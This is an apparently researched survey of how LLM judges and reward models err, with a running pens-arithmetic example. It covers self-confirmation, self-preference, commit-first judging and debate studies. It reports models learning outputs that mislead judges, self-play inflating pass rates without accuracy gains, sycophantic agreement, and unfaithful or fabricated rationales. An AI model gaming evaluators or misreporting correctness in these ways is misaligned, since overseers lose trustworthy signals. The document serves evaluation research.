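# Self-confirmation errors in LLM judges and reward models, and checks on whether premises are sufficient and necessary for a verdict

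## What a model judge does, and what it means for reasons to support a verdict

A model judge is a language model that grades answers written by language models, sometimes including its own. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many tasks (essays, advice, open-ended explanations) have no answer key that a simple program could use. A judge receives a question and one or more answers, called *candidates*, and returns a *verdict*, which may be a score, an accept or reject decision, or a preference between two candidates. Most judges also write a *rationale* giving their reasons. A *premise* is any single claim in the rationale that the judge offers as support for the verdict.

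The running example is a small arithmetic problem. A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and gives away 15 pens. How many pens are left? The correct answer is 81, because 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 15 = 81. The candidate's answer is 91, so a competent judge rejects it.

### What goes in and what comes out

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of the practice, describes three ways to set up a judge. The judge can score a single answer, compare two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie, or grade with a reference solution. In the pens example, the judge would see 91 alone, 91 beside 81, or 91 with a worked solution ending in 81. Under the sample instructions in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge responds to a single answer with a step-by-step analysis and then a whole number from 1 to 10,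 and to a pair with one of three labels (A, B or tie).

In pairwise ranking, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared, while single scores can miss small differences and tend to drift when the judge model changes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of judges on human students' mathematics, associates pairwise ranking mainly with collecting preferences, and single scores with work that needs an absolute judgment, such as reward modelling and educational feedback. Scoring one student's solution against a reference is also more sensitive to logical validity and missing steps, so the judge's reasons start to matter there.

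A *reward model* scores answers to provide the training signal for another model. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a function R(p, τ) = r, where p is the problem, τ (tau) is the candidate's reasoning and answer, and r is a number. The survey divides these models into two families.

*Discriminative* reward models output only a number. Engineers usually build one by replacing the layer of a language model that predicts the next word with a layer that produces a single value. A common training method uses pairs of answers and minimises −log σ(R(p, τ⁺) − R(p, τ⁻)), where τ⁺ is the answer people preferred, τ⁻ is the one they rejected, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This trains the model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one, but not to give reasons, so when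 such a model gives 91 a high score there is no rationale to inspect.

*Generative* reward models write a critique before producing a reward. The reward is either the score stated in the critique or the probability the model assigns to a word such as "Yes" after the critique. According to the survey, generative models typically outperform discriminative ones built on the same base model in some reasoning tasks, especially picking the best of several answers. They are also slower. Developers use both kinds to select among answers before a user sees one, to filter model-written training data, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts and uses the reward to determine which behaviour to reinforce.

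Whether writing reasons first pays off in training is a question that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested directly. They treated one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its verdicts, some with reasoning and some without. On pairwise comparisons an 8-billion-parameter judge matched the gold standard 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it. The gap in use was much wider. Models trained against score-only judges earned ever higher rewards from those judges while their marks from the gold standard eventually fell. Models trained against reasoning judges scored well with the gold standard too, but they did so by learning to write outputs that mislead judges. So a judge that reasons is harder to fool in one way and still open to being fooled. (The paper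 uses "LLM-judge" for reward models as well, and the overlap is real: the same model is a judge when it grades a benchmark and a reward model when its grade trains something.)

### Two kinds of error

For a judge that accepts or rejects candidates, the *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong candidates it accepts, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of right candidates it rejects. Accepting 91 is a false positive, and rejecting 81 would be a false negative.

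Accuracy alone does not distinguish false positives from false negatives. If 90 of 100 candidate answers are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is 90% accurate, with a false-negative rate of zero and a false-positive rate of 100%. Its verdicts are useless as a training signal because every answer gets the same reward.

Zheng and colleagues reported an early count of false positives, cases in which a judge calls an incorrect answer correct. They gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 made this error in 14 of 20 judgments with the ordinary prompt, in 6 of 20 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 3 of 20 when it included a reference solution. With only ten questions and a model from 2023, these results are weak evidence of rates today. A more lasting result is that GPT-4 could solve one elementary problem when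 asked separately but misjudged it after seeing the candidates' answers, so lack of ability does not explain that error.

### Self-confirmation and its neighbours

*Self-confirmation* is a judge's tendency to accept a conclusion because it has already reached, adopted or written it. For example, a judge might read the candidate, adopt 91 as the answer, then check the subtraction and get 91 again only because it had already adopted that answer. Such a check adds no evidence that 91 is correct. The term is not settled, and researchers also use "confirmation bias", "anchoring" and "rationalization" for parts of what it covers.

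Two other tendencies look similar from outside. In *self-preference*, a judge rates text from its own model above equally good text from others. Zheng and colleagues called this effect self-enhancement bias but could not establish it with their data. In *sycophancy*, a model flatters a user by saying what they seem to want to hear, such as agreeing when the user writes "I'm fairly sure it's 91."

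An experimenter can distinguish self-confirmation, self-preference and flattery by changing one thing at a time. To test for self-confirmation, the experimenter keeps the candidate and the user's message fixed and varies whether the judge has already committed to 91. The test for self-preference varies which model wrote the solution, and the test for flattery varies the user's stated opinion. When a model grades its own answers, it is both the author of the text and already committed to the conclusion, so an experiment made only of such cases can show that the model is too lenient with itself, but not whether self-preference or self-confirmation is responsible.

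### When premises support a verdict

Write the premises of a rationale as P₁, P₂ and so on up to Pₙ, and the verdict as V. The premises are *sufficient* if, taken as true, they are enough to establish the verdict:

(P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ) ⇒ V

Here ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means that whenever the left side is true, the right side is too. A premise P is *necessary* if the verdict holds only when the premise does:

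V ⇒ P

which amounts to the claim that if P is false, V is false. González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, use these same two forms as their starting point for testing how language models reason.

A test of sufficiency assumes that the premises are true. *Premise support* is the separate question of whether they are true, or at least backed by the material being judged. A rationale can have either without the other, as in the example of the pens.

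| Rationale | Verdict on 91 | Are the premises true? | Are they enough? | What remains after deleting the key premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 15 = 81; the candidate has 91" | Reject | Yes | Yes | 96 and 91, with nothing to connect them |
| "The steps are clear" | Accept | Perhaps | No | Nothing, and the argument is no weaker |
| "91 is correct" | Accept | No | Yes, trivially | Nothing |
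| "12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 15 = 91" | Accept | The subtraction is false | Yes | 96, which does not lead to 91 |

"The steps are clear" may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether 91 is right. Other weak premises are harder to spot. A judge might write that 6 − 5 = 1 and that 91 ends in 1. This is correct and relevant, and it would have ruled out an answer of 92. But 81 also ends in 1, so the premise doesn't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

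A circular rationale passes both logical tests. The premise "91 is correct" is sufficient for the verdict that 91 is correct, because V ⇒ V is always true, and it is necessary for the same reason. Only premise support can catch a premise that merely repeats the verdict, but checking whether "91 is correct" is true requires solving the problem, which the rationale was supposed to do. The repetition is often better disguised, for example as "the final figure matches the number of pens remaining", so a checker needs an explicit rule that no premise may restate the verdict in other words.

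The reasoning in the last rationale in the table is valid, but its subtraction is wrong. If 96 − 15 were 91, the candidate would be right, so a test of sufficiency alone approves the rationale and doesn't catch the false positive. Deleting the subtraction line shows that the verdict depends on it, because the remaining premise gives no way to reach 91. A reviewer who has time to redo only one calculation can then choose that one.

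Strict necessity is a demanding standard, because a premise fails it whenever another argument could support the same verdict. For example, a judge could reject 91 because 96 − 15 = 81, but it could also add the 15 pens back to 91, get 106, and see that the shop had only 96. A more practical test is whether the other premises in the rationale would still support the verdict if this one were removed. Even this test misleads when a rationale contains both calculations and premises are removed one at a time. Each calculation seems unnecessary because the other still supports the verdict, but removing both leaves no case against 91.

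### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Everything so far can be checked on paper. One can also delete a premise and have the judge decide again, and then the answer comes in frequencies. The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied the standard vocabulary for this in work on causes. Let X stand for whether a given premise is in the rationale and Y for whether the judge accepts the candidate. Write x for "the premise is there" and x′ for "it is absent", y for "the judge accepts" and y′ for "it rejects". A subscript marks a supposition: y with subscript x means "the judge would accept if the premise were put in", whatever actually happened. P( … | … ) is the probability of what stands before the bar, given what stands after it. As Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, state them, the two quantities are

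- probability of necessity: PN = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y)
- probability of sufficiency: PS = P(yₓ | x′, y′)

The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the judge would have rejected without the premise, given that the premise was present and the judge accepted. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that adding the premise would have led the judge to accept, given that the premise was missing and the judge rejected. A combined probability, that the judge would accept with the premise and reject without it, has since been applied to steps of reasoning. Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* explains that sufficiency measures whether a cause can produce the effect, while necessity measures whether anything else would have produced it anyway.

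In an example small enough to count by hand, González and Nori consider how being divisible by 3 bears on being divisible by 6 for the whole numbers from 1 to 400. Of these, 66 are divisible by 6, and none of them would be if it were not divisible by 3, so PN is 1. Another 267 are not divisible by 3. If they were, the 134 even ones would be divisible by 6 and the odd ones still would not, so PS is 134/267, or about 0.50.

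A premise can be necessary for a verdict and still be far from sufficient. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives the example of a fire that starts when someone strikes a match. The fire needed both the match and oxygen, so the two are equally necessary. But PS for the match is roughly the probability that oxygen is present, which is close to 1, while PS for the oxygen is roughly the probability that someone strikes a match, which is close to 0. The premise "The question asks how many pens are left" is like the oxygen, because every sensible verdict on 91 needs it but it does not determine what the verdict should be.

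Pearl also considers a version in which one fair coin decides whether oxygen and a struck match are both present or both absent. If someone strikes the match regardless of the coin, there is a fire half the time, because oxygen is there half the time. But PS for the match is 0, because the part after the bar limits it to situations with no match and no fire. Oxygen is missing in all of those, so striking a match would do nothing. The rate at which a judge accepts after someone inserts a premise is therefore not, in general, the probability that the premise is sufficient.

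Tian and Pearl show that frequencies alone do not determine PN or PS. In an invented example, an experimenter inserts "the steps are clear" into rationales at random, and the judge accepts 80% of the candidates with it and 40% without it. Their formulas then put PN between 0.50 and 0.75, and PS between 0.67 and 1. Getting single values requires further assumptions. For example, if the premise never turns an acceptance into a rejection, PN is 0.50 and PS is 0.67. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, obtain unique values from added assumptions of independence.

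Model judges are in one respect easier to study than fires or patients, because an experimenter can run the same judge on the same candidate with and without the premise, hold the random choices fixed, and see both outcomes. If the random choices vary between runs, the experimenter can't see both outcomes under the same conditions, which is also the problem with fires and patients.

### A good argument and a faithful one

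PN and PS measure how much the verdict depends on a premise, not whether it should. The false premise "96 − 15 = 91" could score close to 1 on both if the judge made the subtraction error itself and relied on the result.

People often confuse whether a rationale is a good argument with whether it is *faithful*. The argument is good if its premises are true and sufficient for the verdict. It is faithful if the judge's verdict actually came from it.

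Picture a judge that rejects 91 and gives the flawless rationale from the first row of the table. An experimenter changes the subtraction line to read 91 and asks for the verdict again. The judge still rejects. Perhaps it had settled on rejection before it wrote a word, or was reacting to something else, such as how short the candidate's solution was. The argument was good and the verdict did not depend on it. (There is an innocent reading too, which is that the judge noticed the planted error and redid the sum. A verdict that fails to move is evidence of unfaithfulness, not proof.)

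The judge that accepted 91, citing "96 − 15 = 91", would reject it if that line were corrected to 81. Its argument was therefore faithful as far as this test can show, even though the arithmetic was wrong.

Which question matters depends on how the rationale will be used. Someone deciding whether to believe a single verdict can check the argument and ignore how the judge reached the verdict. Someone who wants to predict what the judge will do with the next candidate, or to correct the judge by correcting its reasons, needs the rationale to be faithful. Zheng and colleagues counted explainability among the main advantages of model judges because they provide explanations along with scores, but an explanation accounts for a score only if the score depended on it.

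## Why judges accept the answers they are shown

Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 misjudged an elementary problem that it could solve on its own. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in several generative reward models, which solved a set of problems and also picked the better of two answers to each one. On the problems that a model had solved correctly, it still picked the worse answer in 14.9% to 35.2% of cases, depending on the model. Random guessing would pick the worse answer half the time, so being able to solve the problem helped the weakest of these judges surprisingly little.

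In one of their cases, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, derived this when given only the question. As a judge, it was given one candidate answer that reached 4 through the point (2, 2) and another that reached 10. It labeled (2, 2) accurate, rejected (8, 2) as not following from the transformation, and chose the answer of 4.

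Sun and colleagues call the failure rate the solve-to-judge gap and write it P(j = 0 | s = 1), the probability of a wrong judgment given a correct solution. They trace it to models solving problems less well when they are evaluating answers than when they are only answering. Comparing answers is easier for the models. When the prompt included the correct answer, judging accuracy rose to around 95% for every model they tried.

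Judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked eleven judges to mark single answers as correct or incorrect. All eleven marked more answers correct than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. On MMLU Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, judges scored between 0.90 and 0.97 when the candidate answer was right and between 0.46 and 0.75 when it was wrong, counting only questions the judge could answer itself.

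A judge may be biased towards the verdict "correct" because the candidate answer changed its own solution, or because it never attempts the problem and accepts any answer that looks tidy. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to make the judge state its own answer.

### An answer key the judge never sees

Zhou (2026) did this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, after measuring how lenient training can make a judge. The problems come from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems like the one about the pens. A model writes four answers to each training question, then judges them without a reference solution. Zhou pairs an answer the judge accepted with one it rejected and uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the model more likely to produce the accepted answer relative to the rejected one. Then the cycle repeats. Zhou calls this self-play because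 the same model writes and judges the answers.

Throughout training, a separate program compares each final number with the dataset's answer. Neither the judge nor the training process receives the result. If the judge's pass rate rises but the share of matching answers does not, the judge is over-reporting correct answers.

The main run put Qwen3-4B through two rounds of self-play with three random seeds and tested it on 1,319 problems. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share of all answers that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

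Zhou kept the model's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic to only 0.2 by requiring replies in a short fixed format with reasoning switched off, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. With reasoning on, in a single run on a variant of the test, the same model started at 0.836 accuracy, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only 0.086.

The training method itself does not explain the gap. When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key and kept everything else the same, the gap moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose slightly. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, so the model did not succeed by padding its answers, a known way to exploit judges. These wrong answers were cleanly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

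The effect doesn't always occur. When Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, both produced the answers and judged them, the judge's pass rate inflated in only three of five runs.

### The arithmetic of the gap

Let a be the share of candidates that are right. The judge passes right candidates except for its false negatives, and wrong candidates only through its false positives, so its pass rate is

p = a × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − a) × false-positive rate

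Subtracting a from both sides gives the amount by which the judge over-reports:

p − a = (1 − a) × false-positive rate − a × false-negative rate

Before self-play, a was 0.209, the false-positive rate was 0.651 and the false-negative rate was about 0.036. The formula therefore gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches the observed gap of 0.716 − 0.209. In the mildest of the three runs, self-play raised the false-positive rate to 0.906 and barely changed the other terms. With those values the formula gives about 0.72, close to the average of 0.735 that Zhou measured over all three runs.

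A judge can at most pass every answer, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou presents this as a falsifiable bound, which oversells it a little, since it follows from the definitions. (Zhou's version uses accuracy before training, so it also assumes that training doesn't lower accuracy.) The more important finding is how close the gap came to this limit, reaching 0.735 out of a possible 0.791 with reasoning suppressed and 0.086 out of 0.164 with reasoning on. A lenient judge can make few errors when the model is usually right, but many on tasks at the edge of the model's ability, where a developer most needs a judge.

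### Other judges accept the same mistakes

Qwen3-4B might have learned only its own quirks as a judge, so Zhou showed its answers to judges that were not used in the training.

| Judge | Share of wrong answers it accepts before self-play | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 |
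| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 0.438 | 0.552 |

Every judge accepts more, though Llama's rise is modest. The panel in the last row accepts a candidate only when judges from three model families all accept it, yet it still accepts 55% of the wrong answers in what is again the mildest run, and 65% on average over three runs. If the three judges made their mistakes independently, they would all accept 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 47% of the wrong answers. So the judges' tendency to make the same mistakes explains part of the panel's failure, but most of it comes from how lenient each judge is individually.

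Zhou's explanation is that every such judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer rises with a common "plausibility", then any voting rule under which an extra vote to accept never hurts the candidate will also accept more wrong answers as plausibility rises. Reweighting the votes doesn't prevent this. The proof is sound under its assumption that one shared signal drives all the judges. Real judges are presumably more complicated, but the training results fit the explanation. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that had no role in the reward rose from 56% to 85%.

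### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself does not help much. The standard prompt in Zhou's study already did this when there was no answer key. Even with a stricter prompt to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, the judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers from self-play.

In commit-first judging, the judge still sees the candidate answer but must write "My answer:" and a number before making any comparison. The candidate passes only if the two numbers match. The false-positive rate fell to 0.012. In the sample of 128 problems, which had about ninety wrong candidates, this was a drop from roughly 64 accepted errors to one. The judge's committed number was correct 97% of the time.

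In the pens example, a judge given the recompute prompt can read the candidate's "96 − 15 = 91", write that a recomputation confirms it, and accept the answer. A commit-first judge has to write its own number first. If that number is 81, the mismatch with 91 alone determines the verdict.

Zhou backs this with a bound on the false-positive rate. Take a wrong candidate A, and let S be the answer that the judge commits to, without using A. The judge accepts only if S = A. Since A is wrong, S = A can happen only when S is wrong too. Therefore

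P(accept | wrong candidate) = P(S = A) ≤ P(S is wrong) = 1 − solving accuracy

A judge that answers independently accepts wrong candidates no more often than it errs itself. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems without seeing a candidate, so its rate of accepting wrong candidates should be at most about 0.07. The commit-first rate of 0.012 is well below that, as expected, because the judge accepts a wrong candidate only when it makes the same mistake.

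The recompute prompt's 0.719 is ten times the ceiling, so it could not have come from a judge that solved each problem independently and then compared answers. Zhou treats the excess of 0.649 as a measure of anchoring and uses a standard inequality to convert it into at least 1.2 bits of information passing from the candidate into the judge's "own" solution. As Zhou acknowledges, this conversion holds only if the judge actually solved the problem and compared answers as instructed. A judge that skipped the calculation and approved the candidate based on how it looked would show the same excess. We can therefore conclude from the excess that the verdict wasn't independent, but not whether the judge copied the answer or never did the calculation.

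The comparison between the prompts is also less controlled than Zhou suggests. Under the recompute prompt the judge assigns a score, while commit-first judging checks whether two numbers match, so it removes the judge's discretion as well as forcing an early answer. Zhou also limited the ordinary judge to 256 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In the runs with Gemma, a Qwen3-4B solver that never saw the candidate had reasoning switched on and a limit of 2,048 tokens. It accepted 0.5% to 1% of wrong answers, while the same model as an ordinary judge accepted 62% to 64%. Some of that difference could come from the longer calculation, and giving the ordinary judge the same allowance would measure this effect.

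Still, the effect is very large and it recurs. A Llama-3.1-8B judge accepted only 3.5% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. When Zhou repeated the self-play loop with the solver's verdict as the reward, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward stopped the inflation, but the model's arithmetic accuracy stayed flat there as well.

All of this evidence comes from one single-author preprint that tested no model above 14 billion parameters. The main runs suppress reasoning, and a program can check the final answers by matching.

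### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Under exact matching, a judge rejects a right answer whenever its own answer is wrong, but accepts a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. So a judge that solves 60% of the problems will reject about 40% of the right answers, even though it may accept very few wrong ones. If the judge in the pens example mistakenly commits to 91, it will accept 91 and reject 81.

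The judge and the candidate are more likely to share a mistake when they come from the same model, or from models with similar training. The bound still holds as long as the judge doesn't use the candidate, but the false-positive rate can get closer to it, and the bound is high for a weak solver.

Lin and colleagues tested a method similar to commit-first judging. They had each judge answer the question in advance, then put that answer into the judging prompt as the reference. On MMLU Pro, this beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that could solve more than about half of the questions, and they expect the threshold to differ between datasets. They put more weight on the finding that the self-made reference raised the correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly by about 0.35 on average, after allowing for whether the candidate was right. This correlation can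 rise even if a judge gets worse overall, because a judge tied to its own answer tends to judge best on the questions it can solve. The benefit for developers is that they can better predict how well a model will judge from its exam score.

The same threshold appears in code. Zhou had judges select one of 16 programs per problem, all written by Qwen3-1.7B, and compared the judges' approval of the selected programs with the results of hidden tests. When the judges committed to a solution first, over-reporting fell from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but rose from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

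Another option is to train the judge to solve while it judges. In the S2J method of Sun and colleagues, the judge writes its own solution and then its verdict, and it receives half a point for each that is correct. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way cut its solve-to-judge gap from 37.3% to 21.1%. The gap fell only to 30.4% when training rewarded just the verdict, and it rose to 44.5% when training rewarded just the solution.

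That last figure is the most useful. A judge can write a correct solution and then give a verdict without using it, and the reward for solving does not discourage this. Zhou's matching rule enforces the link between solution and verdict from outside the judge, whereas S2J has to train the judge to make that link. After training, the judge still misjudged a fifth of the problems it could solve.

### When there is no single right answer

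Two good essays on the same subject will not match, so the matching rule can't be used outside mathematics and quizzes, and the bound no longer applies. The method already lost some of its benefit in the code experiment, where the judge had to compare its solution with the candidate by reading both, because two correct programs can look quite different. The 8-billion-parameter judge kept more than half of its over-reporting.

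For open-ended tasks, Sun and colleagues use a second reward model to score the judge's own attempt and both candidates. The judge earns its half point for solving if its attempt's score is closer to the better candidate's than to the worse one's, and only on pairs that the second model ranks in the same order as the human graders. On a benchmark of human preferences, accuracy rose from 60.4% before training to 64.3%, compared with 62.7% after training on verdicts alone. The gain is small, and the method checks only that the judge's attempt is of decent quality, so an essay that disagrees with everything in the better candidate can still earn the half point.

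Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a marking scheme, or to tests that a program can run, but leaves this for future work. Before reading an essay, the judge might list the facts a good essay must get right and the objections it must answer. A fixed list would stop the judge from choosing standards to suit the essay, but the judge would still have the essay in view when deciding whether it meets each item.

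### Checking an answer on its own terms

A judge can adopt the candidate's description of the problem as well as its final answer, and then check everything carefully against that description.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) encountered this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* while testing whether a critic helps a judge. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the debate version, a critic also agrees or disagrees with the proposer and gives reasons. The tasks were competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids of coloured cells and applies it to a new grid.

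In one puzzle, the proposer claimed that the output consisted of four quadrants: the original input, two mirrored copies, and the original again at the bottom right. The judge confirmed that each row of the grid fitted this rule and accepted the answer, which had 165 wrong cells. One of the puzzle's worked examples contradicted the rule for the bottom-right quadrant, but the judge never checked the rule against the examples.

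Elasky and colleagues call this frame inheritance. It is harder to spot than a circular rationale because the judge actually works through the problem and its steps are all correct. The premises "the rule is R" and "the grid follows R" are sufficient for the verdict, but the first premise, which the judge took from the candidate, lacks support.

In the ARC puzzles, frame inheritance appeared in 89% to 100% of the judges' false positives and in 85% to 100% of the critics' endorsements of wrong answers. These percentages call for some caution because a single model, Claude Opus, labelled all the transcripts and no human checked a sample of the labels. On the programming problems, the two weaker judges mostly made a cruder mistake, restating the proposer's claims as if that were a check.

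Reading the proposer's explanation made both judges more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong, but reduced their total errors. Without the explanation, Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly accepted an ARC answer on 16.0% of all puzzles and wrongly rejected one on 21.0%. With it, those rates were 27.7% and 2.5%. Gemini 3 Flash shifted the same way. Hiding the explanation would therefore reduce false positives, but the judges would also reject more right answers.

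A critic can give the judge a competing view of an answer. One programming task asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program used n as the smallest possible total, but the correct minimum is 2n − 1. Without the critic, the judge reran the sample inputs from the problem statement, which the program handles correctly, and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried three nodes with a total of 3, an input that nobody in the debate had run, and found the bug.

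Adding a critic helped in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at this, and the judges did less checking after it had spoken. The judge gpt-oss-20b did its own verification in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, and in 16% to 31% with one. In one case the critic identified an input on which the program failed, and this judge dismissed the objection by citing a line of code that did not exist. Elasky and colleagues treat their account of when a critic helps as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. Nearly all of any benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

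### How much of this is self-preference?

Self-preference is an alternative explanation for why a model judges its own answers leniently. The evidence for it looks weaker after accounting for how often the model's answer was better.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers to test whether judges are right to prefer their own answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code, seeing each pair in both orders. Much of the self-preference was justified. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in about 97% of the cases where it chose its own. Models that were better at solving the tasks preferred their own answers more, and were mostly right to do so.

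Chen and colleagues measured how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 86% of these pairs on mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to choose their own answer. Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict lowered these rates, and models trained to reason at length had the lowest.

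Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that this measure selects for trouble. Every pair in it involves a question the judge has already failed, so the judge is likely to be confused about that question, and might prefer a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Their control is simple. Keep the question and the right answer, replace the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model, and ask again. Self-preference is the difference:

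Δ = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer)

They applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, with 16 models and 9 datasets. About half of the reported effects lost statistical significance, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a negative one. For example, Qwen2.5-7B picked its own wrong answers 30% of the time on a reading-comprehension test, but subtracting the control left −6.5 points, meaning that it picked other models' wrong answers slightly more often. The introduction also attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, but the abstract uses the same figure for a different quantity, so the counts above are safer to rely on.

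Some self-preference remains. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9B still had a surplus of 22.9 points, down from 43.5. On the same data, the surplus for Qwen2.5 models was about zero up to 3 billion parameters, then 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that stronger models hold more strongly to their own errors. But AlpacaEval has no answer key. A panel of three other models decided which answer was worse, so part of the surplus could be disagreement with the panel.

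The two studies also differ on whether step-by-step reasoning reduces self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that it does once their control is in place. Both results could be true, because reasoning may help a judge reject wrong answers from any author, which would lower the raw rate without changing the difference.

Even the surviving surplus is ambiguous, because the control ensures that both answers are wrong but not that they are the same. Suppose a judge tends to compute 91 for the pens. Its earlier answer was 91, and the other model's wrong answer was 86. The judge will prefer 91 because it arrives at 91 again, and it would do so even if another model had written that answer. This is self-confirmation, but in the data it looks the same as self-preference. A sharper test would have the judge choose between its own solution and another model's when both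 end in 91.

Zhou's audit suggests what such a test might find. After self-play, Qwen3-4B accepted 90.6% of the wrong answers it had written, and Gemma accepted 91.8% of them.

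## Why a judge's reasoning defends its first conclusion

A judge that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict can catch its own mistake. In the pens example, a judge inclined to accept 91 could redo the subtraction, get 81 and reject the answer. But the reasoning can also build a case for 91. The judge may lean towards a verdict before it writes anything and then select evidence that supports it. Even if it finds evidence against that verdict, it may still give it.

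A judge's defense of its first conclusion resembles what psychologists call confirmation bias in people, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that fit what they already believe. Several of the most detailed studies of this bias in language models are about models answering questions, not judging answers.

### How a leaning gets into the reasoning

In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split this into two stages. Let Q be the question, R the written reasoning, A the answer, and B the model's belief about the answer before it reasons. Then

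P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes this reasoning, and the second is the probability that it gives this answer given that reasoning. B appears in both, so a belief can change which reasons the model writes and what it concludes from them. The equation is the standard rule for splitting a joint probability, so it would hold for an unbiased model too. Experiments are needed to show whether B changes either factor.

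Wan and colleagues measured the strength of a model's beliefs by having it answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning first and recording the probability pᵢ it gave to each of the n options. They then computed the normalized entropy of these probabilities, −(1/log n) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. Lower entropy means a stronger belief. With four options, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.12, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.92.

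One study tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and analysed one of them, Mistral-7B, most closely on commonsense questions. When Mistral's belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning, used more of it to explain the chosen answer and less to rule out the others, and more often supported its original choice.

A confident model is often right, and good reasoning about an easy question is short and agrees with the first answer, so that pattern alone does not show bias. The questions that Mistral got confidently wrong are better evidence of it. Reasoning seldom corrected those answers, and the more confident Mistral was in a wrong answer, the more of its final errors came from the reasoning it had written.

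For the second stage, Wan and colleagues gave one model reasoning written by another. They chose cases where the reasoning contained enough information to answer the question but supported a different answer from the first model's initial choice. The first model followed the reasoning only 38% to 51% of the time when its belief was strong, compared with 57% to 83% when its belief was weak. It may sometimes have been right not to follow the reasoning, since the experiment didn't measure whether the reasoning was correct.

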